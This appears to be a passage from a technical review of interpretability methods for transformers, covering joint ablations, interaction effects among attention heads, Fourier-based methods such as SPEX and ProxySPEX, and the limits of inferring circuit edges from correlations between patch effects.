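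In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), ablating attention heads and MLP neurons together in the medical model AlphaMed-8B had an effect 24% smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The paper calls this redundancy, but components that can replace each other would produce a joint effect larger than the sum. A smaller joint effect is more typical of a chain in which the heads feed the neurons. The paper reports this as a single, unreplicated measurement and found much smaller interactions in the other models.

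In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) searched for IOI circuits in Qwen2.5-1.5B and found interactions between components in different layers for three of five prompt pairs. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) argues that pair effects matter little for ranking neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, the summed interactions of neuron pairs barely correlated with the error left by adding the neurons' individual effects. However, the test included only neurons with high individual scores, so it couldn't find pairs that single-neuron tests miss.

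Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested whether heads are better selected by scoring them jointly than individually. They built sets of up to 12 heads in Pythia-410M by repeatedly adding the head that most improved the set's joint score. These sets outperformed sets of the same size chosen by single-head patching in all four conditions, by 0.015 to 0.169 on a scale with a maximum of 2. The search still began with a shortlist based on individual scores, so it might have excluded heads that matter only in combination.

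### Can the interaction serve as a warning?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should use interactions as a diagnostic instead of trying to eliminate them. A large interaction means that a head's score depends on the state of the rest of the model. Measuring the interaction for all 144 heads takes 288 patched runs per prompt pair. In the IOI circuit, the sign of a head's interaction broadly matches the head's role. They caution that the heads in this circuit fall into unusually distinct groups, and that researchers already knew the groups' roles.

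Their data also show that a component with a small noising effect is not necessarily safe to ignore. The table compares the noising effect of six backup heads before and after ablating the three name movers.

| Backup head | Name movers intact | Name movers ablated | Interaction with the head's bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | +0.113 | +0.098 | −0.368 |
| 10.1 | +0.110 | +0.127 | −0.146 |
| 9.0 | −0.024 | −0.015 | −0.100 |
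| 10.6 | +0.177 | +0.274 | −0.132 |
| 10.2 | +0.052 | +0.312 | −0.074 |
| 11.2 | −0.359 | +0.237 | +0.002 |

Head 11.2 changes from harmful to helpful when the name movers are removed, yet its interaction with its bypass is almost zero. Head 10.10 has the largest such interaction in the table, but its effect barely changes when the name movers are removed. The four-run formula only compares a head's effect when everything else is clean with its effect when everything else is corrupted. Those two effects can be the same even if the head's effect is very different when only a few other heads are corrupted.

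The diagnostic can therefore show that a single-component score is unreliable, but not that it is reliable. Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that only a full combinatorial search is guaranteed to account for every interaction, and that such a search is impossible for large models.

Testing components in pairs may often be enough. When Gong and colleagues used only the pairwise interactions between each candidate and the three name movers, their score for finding backups fell only from 0.941 to 0.927. But head 11.2 has an interaction of +0.008 with name mover 9.9, compared with +0.596 with all three name movers together. The difference could come from one of the other two name movers or from the group as a whole, and telling which requires more joint patches.

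## Can random joint ablations find interactions without testing every pair?

Ablating one pair of components gives information about that pair only, while ablating a random half of 96 attention heads removes 1,128 pairs at once. After a few thousand such runs, a researcher can use regression to estimate which pairs and larger groups have joint effects. This works if only a few interactions are large (sparsity) and each involves only a few components (low order). Random ablation saves the most runs for groups of three or more and for models with many components. With about a hundred components, testing every pair can take fewer runs than random ablation.

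### Regression without interactions

The simplest version gives each component one score and predicts the output by adding the scores of the components that aren't ablated. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, fitted such scores to random ablations of image classifiers. They used 50,000 ablations for a network with 2,306 components and 200,000 for one with 82,944, more runs than ablating each component separately would take. But the fitted scores predicted the output under new random ablations more accurately than scores from single ablations did, presumably because each one averages a component's effect over many states of the other components.

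When only a few attention heads matter, regression can take far fewer evaluations than ablating each head separately. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that Llama-3.1 8B needs for school mathematics problems. They zeroed random sets of the model's 1,024 heads, balanced so that each head was zeroed about equally often. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that sets most scores to zero. Each evaluation in the table is one pass through a set of 100 questions.

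| How the five heads were chosen | Evaluations | Drop in accuracy when all five are zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero each head, keep the worst, repeat five times | 5,120 | 55.4 points |
| Zero each head once | 1,024 | 47.9 points |
| Balanced random sets and Lasso | 100 | 48.4 points |

The regression needed a tenth as many evaluations as single ablations to find five heads that did as much damage when ablated, but most of them were different heads. With 100 evaluations, its top five included on average only a third of the single-ablation top five, and with 300 it included just over half. Two heads cause most of the damage, so the other three can vary without changing the result much. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) reports similar results in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Random ablations recovered the dominant arithmetic head in Qwen2.5-7B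 but not every set of five heads found by direct ablation.

### Interactions as Fourier coefficients

A linear model treats interactions as noise. To measure them, let $f(S)$ be the output when the model keeps the set of components $S$ and a researcher ablates the rest. With $n$ components there are $2^n$ such sets, and any $f$ has a Fourier expansion:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T), \qquad F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} f(S).$$

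Here $T$ runs over every set of components, and $|S \cap T|$ is how many members of $T$ the model keeps. The coefficient $F(T)$ measures how much the output depends on the members of $T$ jointly. For two components, four runs give all the coefficients:

$$F(\{1\}) = \tfrac14\left[f(\emptyset) - f(\{1\}) + f(\{2\}) - f(\{1,2\})\right],$$
$$F(\{1,2\}) = \tfrac14\left[f(\emptyset) - f(\{1\}) - f(\{2\}) + f(\{1,2\})\right].$$

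The formula for $F(\{2\})$ swaps the two components, and $F(\emptyset)$ is the average of the four outputs. If the model answers correctly only with both components intact, the outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then $F(\{1\}) = \tfrac14(0 - 0 + 0 - 1) = -0.25$ and $F(\{1,2\}) = \tfrac14(0 - 0 - 0 + 1) = 0.25$. A negative coefficient for a single component means keeping that component raises the output.

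| Structure | $f(\emptyset)$ | $f(\{1\})$ | $f(\{2\})$ | $f(\{1,2\})$ | $F(\{1\})$ | $F(\{2\})$ | $F(\{1,2\})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add up | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Exactly one needed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The pair coefficient is a quarter of the interaction that a four-run test measures. In a larger model, it is a quarter of that interaction averaged over every combination of the other components' states. Single-component coefficients are also averaged over the other components' states, so a backup head can have a sizeable coefficient even if ablating it in the intact model changes nothing.

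### Decoding interactions with SPEX

A hundred components form about 79 million sets of up to five, too many to include in a regression one by one. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid listing them by choosing the ablations according to an error-correcting code, as used to send messages over noisy channels:

1. Choose 256 ablation patterns with a structure that sorts all the coefficients into 256 groups. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives the sum of the coefficients in each group. Because few coefficients are large, many groups contain only one large coefficient.
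2. Repeat the patterns with a chosen set of components switched from kept to ablated, or the reverse. This reverses the sign of $F(T)$ if the switched set includes an odd number of the members of $T$.
3. Do this for several switched sets. The pattern of sign changes identifies the members of $T$, and the code corrects some errors caused by noise.
4. Subtract each decoded coefficient from its groups in two other collections of patterns. This may leave another group with a single large coefficient, so repeat until nothing more decodes.

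SPEX needs roughly $C\,2^b\,t \log n$ runs for $n$ features. Kang and colleagues use $C = 3$ collections, $2^b = 256$ groups and $t = 5$, which is roughly the largest interaction the code can decode. For 100 features, this comes to about 20,000 runs, far fewer than the 79 million needed to test every set of up to five features, but more than the 4,950 needed to test each pair once. SPEX has a larger advantage in bigger problems, because going from 100 to 1,000 features with the same settings raises its number of runs by only half, while the number of pairs rises a hundredfold.

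Kang and colleagues developed SPEX to find interactions between words in a prompt rather than between model components. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails", while SPEX detects the interaction between the two words. An earlier method from *Learning to Understand* (2024) combined sparse recovery with group testing, which tests many items at once. Kang and colleagues report that this earlier method fails in practice because its mathematical basis amplifies noise.

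### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy assumption

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by replacing the code with a machine-learning model. The method ablates random subsets and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The fitted trees then serve as a proxy for the network and take less compute to run.

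The algorithm computes the Fourier coefficients directly from the trees, taking half the sum and half the difference of the two branches' coefficients at each split. For example, suppose a tree splits on component 1, then on component 2, and outputs 1 only if both are present. The lower split gives 0.5 for the constant and $(0 - 1)/2 = -0.5$ for component 2. Combining these with the zero branch gives 0.25 for the constant, −0.25 for each component and 0.25 for the pair. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the full proxy's accuracy on two tasks.

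ProxySPEX needs fewer runs because it assumes hierarchy, meaning that if a group has a large coefficient, so do some of its smaller subsets. A tree can then find one member of the group first and add the others in later splits. Butler and colleagues checked this assumption on 20 samples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. For groups with the largest coefficients, an average of over 80% of the subsets made by removing one member also had coefficients among the largest. These groups consisted of words or image patches, so the result is only indirect evidence about attention heads.

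A pair in which both components are needed still fits the hierarchy. Keeping one without the other has no effect, but each has a single coefficient of −0.25 because half of the random ablations keep its partner. The hierarchy breaks only when a component's effects average to zero over its partner's states, as in the last row of the table. Two components whose contributions cancel would behave this way if the output score were the distance from the intact model's output, because ablating either one would change the score but ablating both would leave it unchanged.

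Decision trees handle such pairs badly because no single split improves the prediction. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves that greedy trees need exponentially many samples to learn this function. With 96 components and 5,000 samples, the bound implies that a single greedy tree would leave about 70% of the variance unexplained. Butler and colleagues also found that boosted trees performed poorly on simulated data with five-way interactions but no smaller ones.

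A head that has little effect when patched alone doesn't necessarily break the hierarchy. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) studied ten heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 and found that 4.11, 9.9 and 10.0 had almost no effect when patched alone but contributed in pairs. Their single-head Fourier coefficients could still be large, as with backup heads.

A successor, ProxySHAP, computes the desired interaction score from the trees without first extracting Fourier coefficients. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) reports that this makes computing the score faster, though it doesn't by itself reduce the number of model runs.

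### Interactions between attention heads in Llama

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 231 multiple-choice questions about US history. They used 120 questions to fit the proxy and the remaining 111 to test it. They ran separate experiments on three groups of layers (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), each group containing 96 heads. In each experiment, they zeroed 5,000 random subsets of the heads and recorded the model's accuracy. They also divided each layer's combined head output by the share of heads kept. Each subset took about 1.7 seconds on an Nvidia H100 GPU, so each experiment took roughly 2.5 hours.

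They then used the proxy to choose which heads to keep. One baseline chose heads with a Lasso fitted to the same runs, and the other took the best of 5,000 random subsets of the required size. ProxySPEX gave higher test accuracy than both baselines in every comparison. The table shows the gains for three different shares of heads kept, as marked on a poster that Butler and colleagues presented in December 2025.

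| Layers | Gain, 50% kept | Gain, 66% kept | Gain, 83% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 11% | 2% | 4% |
| 14–16 | 6% | 1% | 5% |
| 30–32 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Each test question accounts for 0.9 percentage points, so the smallest gains amount to one to three questions. The consistent direction of the gains is better evidence than any single gain, although all nine comparisons use the same questions.

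The poster also divides the proxy's spectral energy, the sum of its squared coefficients, between single heads and interactions:

| Layers | Single heads | Interactions within a layer | Interactions across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | 51% | 39% | 10% |

Heads in the same layer work in parallel and can't read each other's output, so none of the growing share within layers can represent an edge from one head to another. That share must come from later parts of the model combining the heads' outputs nonlinearly, or from the experiment itself. The rescaling creates some interaction because it makes the remaining heads in a layer count for more when others are missing. It probably doesn't explain the whole trend, since it applied equally to all three groups. The last column covers only neighbouring layers, so the study doesn't show how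 heads in distant layers, such as 2 and 15, interact.

The 5,000 runs per experiment also exceed the 4,657 needed to run the intact model once and ablate each of the 96 heads and every pair once. Random ablations therefore saved no runs for studying pairs alone, but the same runs also gave information on 142,880 groups of three heads and many larger groups.

Finding a few important heads may not require modelling interactions. Bair and colleagues ran ProxySPEX with 500 evaluations on layers 14–16 of the same model, and zeroing the five heads it chose lowered mathematics accuracy by 41.9 points. They also used their own linear method to search all 1,024 heads with 300 evaluations, and zeroing the heads it chose lowered accuracy by 41.1 points. The test was hard for ProxySPEX because its original study had used ten times as many evaluations.

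### Choosing each ablation from earlier results

The designs above fix all the ablations in advance. Group testing can save runs by using each result to choose the next test. A researcher removes a large group of components and rules out the whole group if the behaviour survives. If the behaviour breaks, they split the group and test the parts. Finding $k$ necessary components among $n$ takes on the order of $k \log n$ tests, provided every group whose removal breaks the behaviour contains a component that is necessary by itself.

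Two components that can replace each other violate that condition, because each half passes on its own after the split. Which one remains then depends on the order of testing, as in ACDC.

In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) tried group splitting on a simulated nerve circuit for walking. In seven searches with different random seeds, it found the published 148-neuron circuit three times and another set of that size twice, in 66 to 97 evaluations. A more general search was still at 221 neurons after 400 evaluations. They also tested 24 random pairs of neurons and found zero interaction in all of them, although another pair had a very strong interaction. When interactions are this sparse, sampling a few pairs at random is a poor way to find them.

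Another approach uses more runs for components whose scores are still uncertain. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) did this to find the most important neurons in a network and reported a nearly tenfold speed-up. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) used a similar method to find attention heads that harm multilingual models. Both average a component's effect over many combinations of the others, but neither reports which components interact.

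### From interactions to edges

Random ablations usually measure a model quite different from the intact one. When each of 96 heads has a 50% chance of being removed, nearly every run keeps between 33 and 63 heads, and practically none keeps all 96. *Shapley Head Pruning* stops sampling once fewer than half the heads remain, so that its estimates reflect models close to the full network.

Removing fewer components at a time reduces the side effects of broad damage, but gives less information about pairs. Quirke zeroed 32 heads at a time, then 8 in a follow-up designed to reduce those side effects. In a model with 1,024 heads, both heads in a given pair are removed in about one run in 1,050 when 32 heads are removed at random, and in about one in 18,700 when 8 are. Removing half the heads raises this to about one run in four.

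Zeroing can also give different results from patching. Khemais applied both to the same circuits in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the measured effects differed by 0.224 to 0.852 on all five prompt pairs. The Fourier formulas would work equally well if ablated heads took their values from a corrupted prompt instead of being set to zero. The fully ablated state would then be close to an ordinary run, but partially ablated states would still mix values from two prompts.

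An interaction has no direction, even when it is measured accurately, because $F(\{u,v\})$ is the same whichever component comes first. For heads in different layers, the architecture determines which comes first, but not whether one feeds the other. The interaction doesn't show this either because, as with paired patching, a chain can give the same four outputs as an unconnected pair. In the IOI study, the strongest cooperation was between induction and S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues had found that these heads were connected, but the interaction alone couldn't have shown that.

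Recording the other components' activations would provide more information. *Experimental Design for Cost-Aware Learning of Causal Graphs* (Lindgren, Kocaoglu and colleagues, 2018) describes a result that about $\log_2 n$ joint interventions are enough to find the direction of every edge among $n$ variables, or eight for 144 variables. But in a transformer those directions are already known, and the method first uses observational data to find which variables are connected. It also assumes that no hidden variable affects several of them.

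A proxy that predicts outputs well can still be wrong about individual interactions. If $\hat{F}$ are the proxy's coefficients, the share of variance it fails to explain over all subsets is

$$1 - R^2 = \frac{\sum_T \left(\hat{F}(T) - F(T)\right)^2}{\sum_{T \neq \emptyset} F(T)^2}.$$

An $R^2$ of 0.9 therefore limits the total error, but leaves room for ten missing interactions that each account for 1% of the variance.

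Researchers can check a proposed interaction by intervening on its members directly. In an example from *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini answered a modified trolley problem correctly only 8% of the time. A method that scores words separately attributed the errors to the word "trolley", but replacing it with synonyms made little difference. SPEX found an interaction between the two uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to nearly zero.

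## Can edges be inferred from correlations between patch effects?

Correlations can suggest which pairs of components to test, but they can't establish that one component feeds another. Once a researcher has patched every component separately on many prompts, they can compute a graph of all the components without running the model again. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri build two graphs this way, one from plain correlations and one from partial correlations. Other researchers skip patching at this stage and correlate the activations of sparse features.

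### From a table of effects to a graph

The starting point is a table with one row per prompt and one column per component. The 120 residual-stream nodes of GPT-2 small give 120 columns. The entry $E_u^{(i)}$ is the patch effect of component $u$ on prompt $i$. The co-influence of two components is the Pearson correlation between their columns:

$$w_{\mathrm{CI}}(u \to v) = \frac{\sum_i (E_u^{(i)} - \bar{E}_u)(E_v^{(i)} - \bar{E}_v)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (E_u^{(i)} - \bar{E}_u)^2 \, \sum_i (E_v^{(i)} - \bar{E}_v)^2}},$$

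where the bar marks an average over prompts. The weight is 1 if the two effects rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 if one falls as the other rises, and 0 if they have no linear relation. After 12,000 forward passes to fill the table for 100 prompts, a laptop can compute all 7,140 correlations in well under a second.

A correlation has no direction, so the arrows follow the order of layers and then tokens. This order still allows the 3,510 pairs that the architecture rules out as causal edges. Of these, 2,970 run from a later token to an earlier one in a higher layer, and 540 join two tokens in the same layer. For the remaining pairs, the order gives a direction but no evidence of an effect.

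Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri also trained a classifier to identify which kind of corrupted prompt had produced a graph. On two kinds with matching name counts, it was right every time, whether or not they enforced the order. A classifier given the raw patch effects did equally well. The graphs therefore preserve differences between the two sets of prompts, but the classifier could succeed even if the arrows pointed the wrong way or the edges weren't causal.

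To keep the graph small, they retain each node's five outgoing edges with the largest absolute weights, including negative ones. The last few nodes have fewer than five possible targets, so the graph always has 585 edges, regardless of the data. A node unrelated to all the others still gets five edges. For example, the first node in the order has 119 possible targets. If its effects were pure noise and the other nodes varied independently, its largest correlation over 50 prompts would typically still be about 0.4.

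### Prompts that raise every effect

Many false edges come from differences between prompts. When a prompt's clean and corrupted scores are far apart, restoring almost any useful component changes the score a lot. Suppose heads A and B write to the output separately, and each restores a roughly fixed share of the gap between the two scores. Their effects might be 1.6 and 0.8 on a prompt with a gap of 8, and 0.4 and 0.2 on a prompt with a gap of 2. The effects rise and fall together because both depend on the size of the gap, which is a confounder, even though neither head reads from the other.

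Partial correlation is the standard remedy. It removes from each variable whatever a third variable can predict linearly, then correlates what is left. With C as the third variable,

$$r_{AB \cdot C} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AC}\, r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AC}^2)(1 - r_{BC}^2)}}.$$

If each head's effect has a correlation of 0.8 with the gap and the heads have nothing else in common, their effects have a correlation of $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. Controlling for the gap gives

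$$\frac{0.64 - 0.8 \times 0.8}{\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.36}} = 0,$$

and the false edge disappears.

For each pair, Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri control for all 118 other nodes at once. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the patch effects, which lists how much each effect varies and how much each pair varies together. With $\Omega = \Sigma^{-1}$ for its inverse, the edge weight is

$$w_{\mathrm{PC}}(u \to v) = -\frac{\Omega_{uv}}{\sqrt{\Omega_{uu}\,\Omega_{vv}}}.$$

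One matrix inversion gives every weight in the graph. The number of steps grows with the cube of the number of nodes, but for 120 nodes it is about 1.7 million, far less arithmetic than one forward pass.

The correction only works for causes that the table measures. The residual stream at the final token after the last layer is an exact stand-in for the gap, which isn't a node, because patching that stream restores the clean logits completely and its patch effect therefore equals the gap. A graph of attention heads alone has no such node, so its partial correlations could still reflect differences in the gap.

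### Components with a shared effect

Controlling for a third component can also create an edge. Suppose the effects of A and B vary independently from prompt to prompt, and C is the final token's stream just after both heads have written to it. Patching C restores both contributions, so its effect is roughly the sum of theirs. If A and B have a correlation of 0 with each other and 0.7 with C, the partial correlation is

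$$\frac{0 - 0.7 \times 0.7}{\sqrt{0.51 \times 0.51}} \approx -0.96.$$

Among prompts where C has the same effect, a larger contribution from A has to come with a smaller one from B. Statisticians call C a collider because two arrows meet there. The rule ignores the sign of the correlation, so the false edge between A and B would easily make the top five.

Controlling for the final token's stream therefore helps if prompts differ in their overall gap, but does harm if A and B contribute independently. The calculation is the same in both cases, so a researcher must already know the structure to tell which result to believe.

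Marrelec and Benali (2009), in *A Theoretical Investigation of the Relationship between Structural Equation Modeling and Partial Correlation*, derived the general rule for linear models of brain activity. Each variable in such a model is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent noise. Writing $K_{ji}$ for the weight of the link from $i$ to $j$, and $V_j$ for the noise variance of $j$, the entry of the inverse covariance matrix is

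$$\Omega_{ij} = -\frac{K_{ij}}{V_i} - \frac{K_{ji}}{V_j} + \sum_{l \neq i,j} \frac{K_{li}\,K_{lj}}{V_l}.$$

The first two terms are direct links between $i$ and $j$, and the sum covers their shared effects. The partial correlation is zero for every choice of weights only if $i$ and $j$ have no direct link and no shared effects. Nearly every pair of heads in a transformer has later heads that can read from both, so few partial correlations would be exactly zero even if the heads' activations followed such a model.

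The terms can also cancel and hide a real edge. Suppose the noise variances are 1, $i$ feeds $j$ with weight 0.25, and both feed $l$ with weight 0.5. Then $\Omega_{ij} = -0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0$, and the edge from $i$ to $j$ is missing from the inferred graph. Marrelec and Benali consider exact cancellation unlikely, but partial cancellation is enough to push an edge out of a node's top five.

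Brain researchers face the same trade-off and have tried combining the two measures. *Distributed network flows generate localized category selectivity in human visual cortex* (2024) uses a method based on plain correlation, partial correlation and multiple regression. Keeping an edge only if both correlations are clearly different from zero would remove the false edge in each of the two examples above. This rule wouldn't help with a pair that has both a shared cause and a shared effect, because both correlations can be large.

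### The PC algorithm is a different method

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri abbreviate partial correlation as "PC", but their graph has nothing to do with the PC algorithm, a well-known method for inferring causes from data. The algorithm takes its name from the first names of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, explain it with four variables, where X and Y both cause Z, and Z causes W:

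1. Join every pair of variables with an undirected edge.
2. Remove the edge between any two variables that are independent. This removes X–Y.
3. Remove the edge between any two variables that become independent after controlling for one neighbour, then for two neighbours, and so on. Controlling for Z removes X–W and Y–W.
4. Find pairs that have no edge between them but share a neighbour. If separating the pair didn't require controlling for that neighbour, point both arrows at it. This gives X → Z ← Y.
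5. Choose directions for other edges so that they create no further collisions of this kind. This gives Z → W, because W → Z would make Z a shared effect of X and W.

A partial-correlation graph of the same data would include a false edge between X and Y, because it controls for their shared effect Z. The PC algorithm avoids this by removing an edge as soon as any set of controls makes the two variables independent. It recovers the right structure, given enough data, if no unmeasured variable causes two of the measured ones and no effects cancel by coincidence. Even then, it can leave some edges undirected. The data can't distinguish u → v → w from u ← v → w, for example, because both imply the same independences. *Scalable Causal Structure Learning* (2023) adds that the standard version's output can depend on the order in which a researcher lists the variables, much as ACDC's depends on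 the order of testing.

Running the PC algorithm on patch effects wouldn't solve the problem, because the algorithm is designed for variables that influence one another. The patch effects of $u$ and $v$ come from separate runs, so neither can cause the other. The effect of an earlier component can even depend on the effect of a later one. If $v$ takes a share $a$ of its value from $u$ and is the only input to the output, then $E_u = aE_v$, so $u$'s effect is large on a given prompt because $v$'s effect is large. A correct causal account of how patch effects vary would therefore still not show how the components are connected.

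### Fewer prompts than nodes

Partial correlations also need more data than these experiments usually have. After subtracting the averages, patch effects measured on 100 prompts can vary in at most 99 independent directions. With 120 nodes, at least 21 independent combinations of patch effects therefore don't vary at all in the sample. Inverting the covariance matrix means dividing by the variance in every direction. Since some of those variances are zero, the matrix has no inverse and the formula for the edge weight can't be used.

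Resampling makes the shortage worse. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri build each graph from a random sample, drawn with replacement, that is 75% as large as the set of prompts it comes from. Even 75 draws from all 100 prompts would include only about 53 distinct prompts on average.

They deal with this by ridge regularisation, which adds a small constant to every diagonal entry of the covariance matrix before inverting it. This raises the variance in every direction by that constant, so none is zero. A direction with no measured variance then contributes 100 to the inverse if the constant is 0.01, and 10 if it is 0.1. The researcher's choice of constant therefore determines the size of the inverse in at least 21 directions, and those directions can influence many edge weights.

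Bernal, Bischoff and colleagues (2021), in *The 'un-shrunk' partial correlation in Gaussian graphical models*, studied a close relative of ridge regularisation that geneticists use for the same reason. It replaces the sample covariance matrix with a weighted average of that matrix and a simple target matrix $T$:

$$\hat{C}^{[\lambda]} = (1 - \lambda)\,\hat{C} + \lambda T.$$

If $\hat{C}$ is a correlation matrix and $T$ is the identity matrix, setting $\lambda = 0.5$ has the same effect on partial correlations as adding 1 to every diagonal entry of $\hat{C}$. Bernal and colleagues give an example with four variables in which this changes the order of the edges by strength. Computed from their covariance matrix, the partial correlation falls from 0.59 to 0.22 for one pair of variables and from 0.38 to 0.27 for another when $\lambda$ increases from 0 to 0.5.

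A reversal like this can change which edges appear in a patch-effect graph, because the top-five rule depends only on the order of the edges. It also makes experiments harder to compare. When Bernal and colleagues duplicated a dataset, which adds no information, the standard method for choosing $\lambda$ picked a different value and the partial correlations changed. In measurements of 102 genes at nine time points, the usual method gave 15 significant edges stronger than 0.1, while extrapolating the partial correlations back to $\lambda = 0$ gave 78.

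The extrapolation corrects a bias but doesn't supply the missing data. The simplest remedy for patch-effect graphs is to use more prompts, since single patches take little computation. Patching 120 nodes on 1,000 prompts takes 120,000 passes, about a sixth of the number needed to patch all the pairs on 100 prompts. Plain correlation doesn't require a matrix inversion, so it can be computed from 100 prompts, but its estimates are noisy and it doesn't remove correlations due to shared causes.

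### Graphs of sparse features

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, apply a more elaborate version of this idea to activations. They average the residual stream of GPT-2 Medium at layer 12 over the tokens of each prompt and use a sparse autoencoder to turn the result into 256 features. They then take the 64 features that are active most often and look for a matrix of weights $W$ that predicts each feature from the others:

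$$C \approx CW.$$

Each row of $C$ is an example, and each column is a feature. $W_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge from feature $i$ to feature $j$. Penalties keep $W$ sparse and free of cycles. The graphs from three sets of reasoning questions, with 300 examples each, had 226 to 260 edges.

All 64 features come from the same averaged activation vector, so the transformer doesn't compute any of them from another. An edge can show that one feature helps predict another, perhaps because both respond to the same earlier component or topic, but it can't show a step in the model's reasoning. The ban on cycles forces the edges into a consistent order, which need not match anything in the network.

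Meherab and colleagues support the causal reading with an intervention score, but the intervention takes place inside the fitted linear model. They set feature $i$ to zero in $C$, recalculate $CW$, and measure the change in the features that $i$ points to. Because the predicted value of feature $j$ on an example is $\sum_k c_k W_{kj}$, the change is always

$$|c_i W_{ij}|,$$

the feature's activation multiplied by the fitted weight. A feature with an activation of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.3 and 0.5 has effects of 0.6 and 1.0, or 0.8 on average. No one has to run GPT-2 to get these numbers, and they would be the same if removing the feature from GPT-2 changed nothing.

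The final score divides the average effect of features with many outgoing edges by that of randomly chosen features. It was 5.65 for the graph, compared with 1.03 when both sets were random. Many random features have no outgoing edges and so have no effect in the fitted model. The calculation uses a denominator of at least 0.001 and caps the ratio at 10, so when the random features have no effect, an effect of 0.8 gives a ratio of 800, which is reduced to 10. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios reached this cap and describe the score as a lower bound. But the same matrix $W$ both selects the features and determines their effects, so a high score isn't evidence about the transformer.

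Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, also began with correlations but then intervened in the model. They connected two features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the tokens of a prompt. They then removed features active on more than 1% of ordinary text and split the graph into connected groups. Some groups corresponded to a concept such as China and others to a relation such as "capital city of".

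To test a group, they switched off its features during a forward pass and amplified another group's features. With the China features off and the Nigeria features amplified, the model answered a question about China's language with "English". The table shows how often such changes produced the intended answer.

| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
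| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

These effects are causal, at least for the first two tasks. On country facts, changing only the most influential feature from each group succeeded less often, in 75% to 83% of cases, so the grouping found useful features that a search for one feature would miss. Deng and colleagues chose and combined some groups by hand, partly by checking which ones changed the answers in a sensible way, so the success rates don't apply to every group the correlations produced.

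The experiments also don't test individual edges, because Deng and colleagues changed all the features in a group together and never cut a connection between two of them. Two features can correlate highly across the tokens of one prompt even if neither drives the other. For example, if both are active only on the word "China", and the word appears once, their correlation is exactly 1. The groups could therefore be sets of features that respond to the same word and affect the answer separately.

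### What correlations leave undetermined

More data of the same kind can't settle such cases. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that scores based only on observed activations and outputs need not determine the effect of an intervention. Suppose two activations are equal on every natural prompt, and the output depends only on the second. Raising the first alone has no effect on the output, but a regression on the first predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1. Observations can't reveal the error because the two activations differ only when someone intervenes.

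The general proof extends this example to any intervention whose average change to the activations lies outside the directions in which the activations naturally vary. For a broad class of models, the same observations are then compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. The problem also arises in practice. Guo and colleagues evaluated effects within groups of at most 11 prompts, and nearly all of the typical change they made to the activations lay outside the directions in which activations varied across those prompts.

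Guo and colleagues then compared two ways of predicting the effect of switching off one feature, in four models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1 8B. Gradient estimates gave the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, while regressions on observed activations did so in only 17% to 35%. Random guessing would get about half right. The regressions did worse partly because they used only the final token, where many features are never active, and a prediction of zero counted as wrong. The comparison still favours gradients, which use information from inside the model that activations alone don't contain.

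Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove a related limit on learning from observations. If two models fit all the data but disagree on some share of interventions, any method that uses only the data must, in the worst case, be wrong on at least half that share. Extra observations reduce this error only if they rule out one of the models. In one experiment, image classifiers trained on 60,000 pictures of coloured digits made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. The colour of each digit was related to its size, so a classifier could use either shape or colour. When Khanzadeh and colleagues edited single digits, the classifiers' answers differed from those based on shape 26% of the time.

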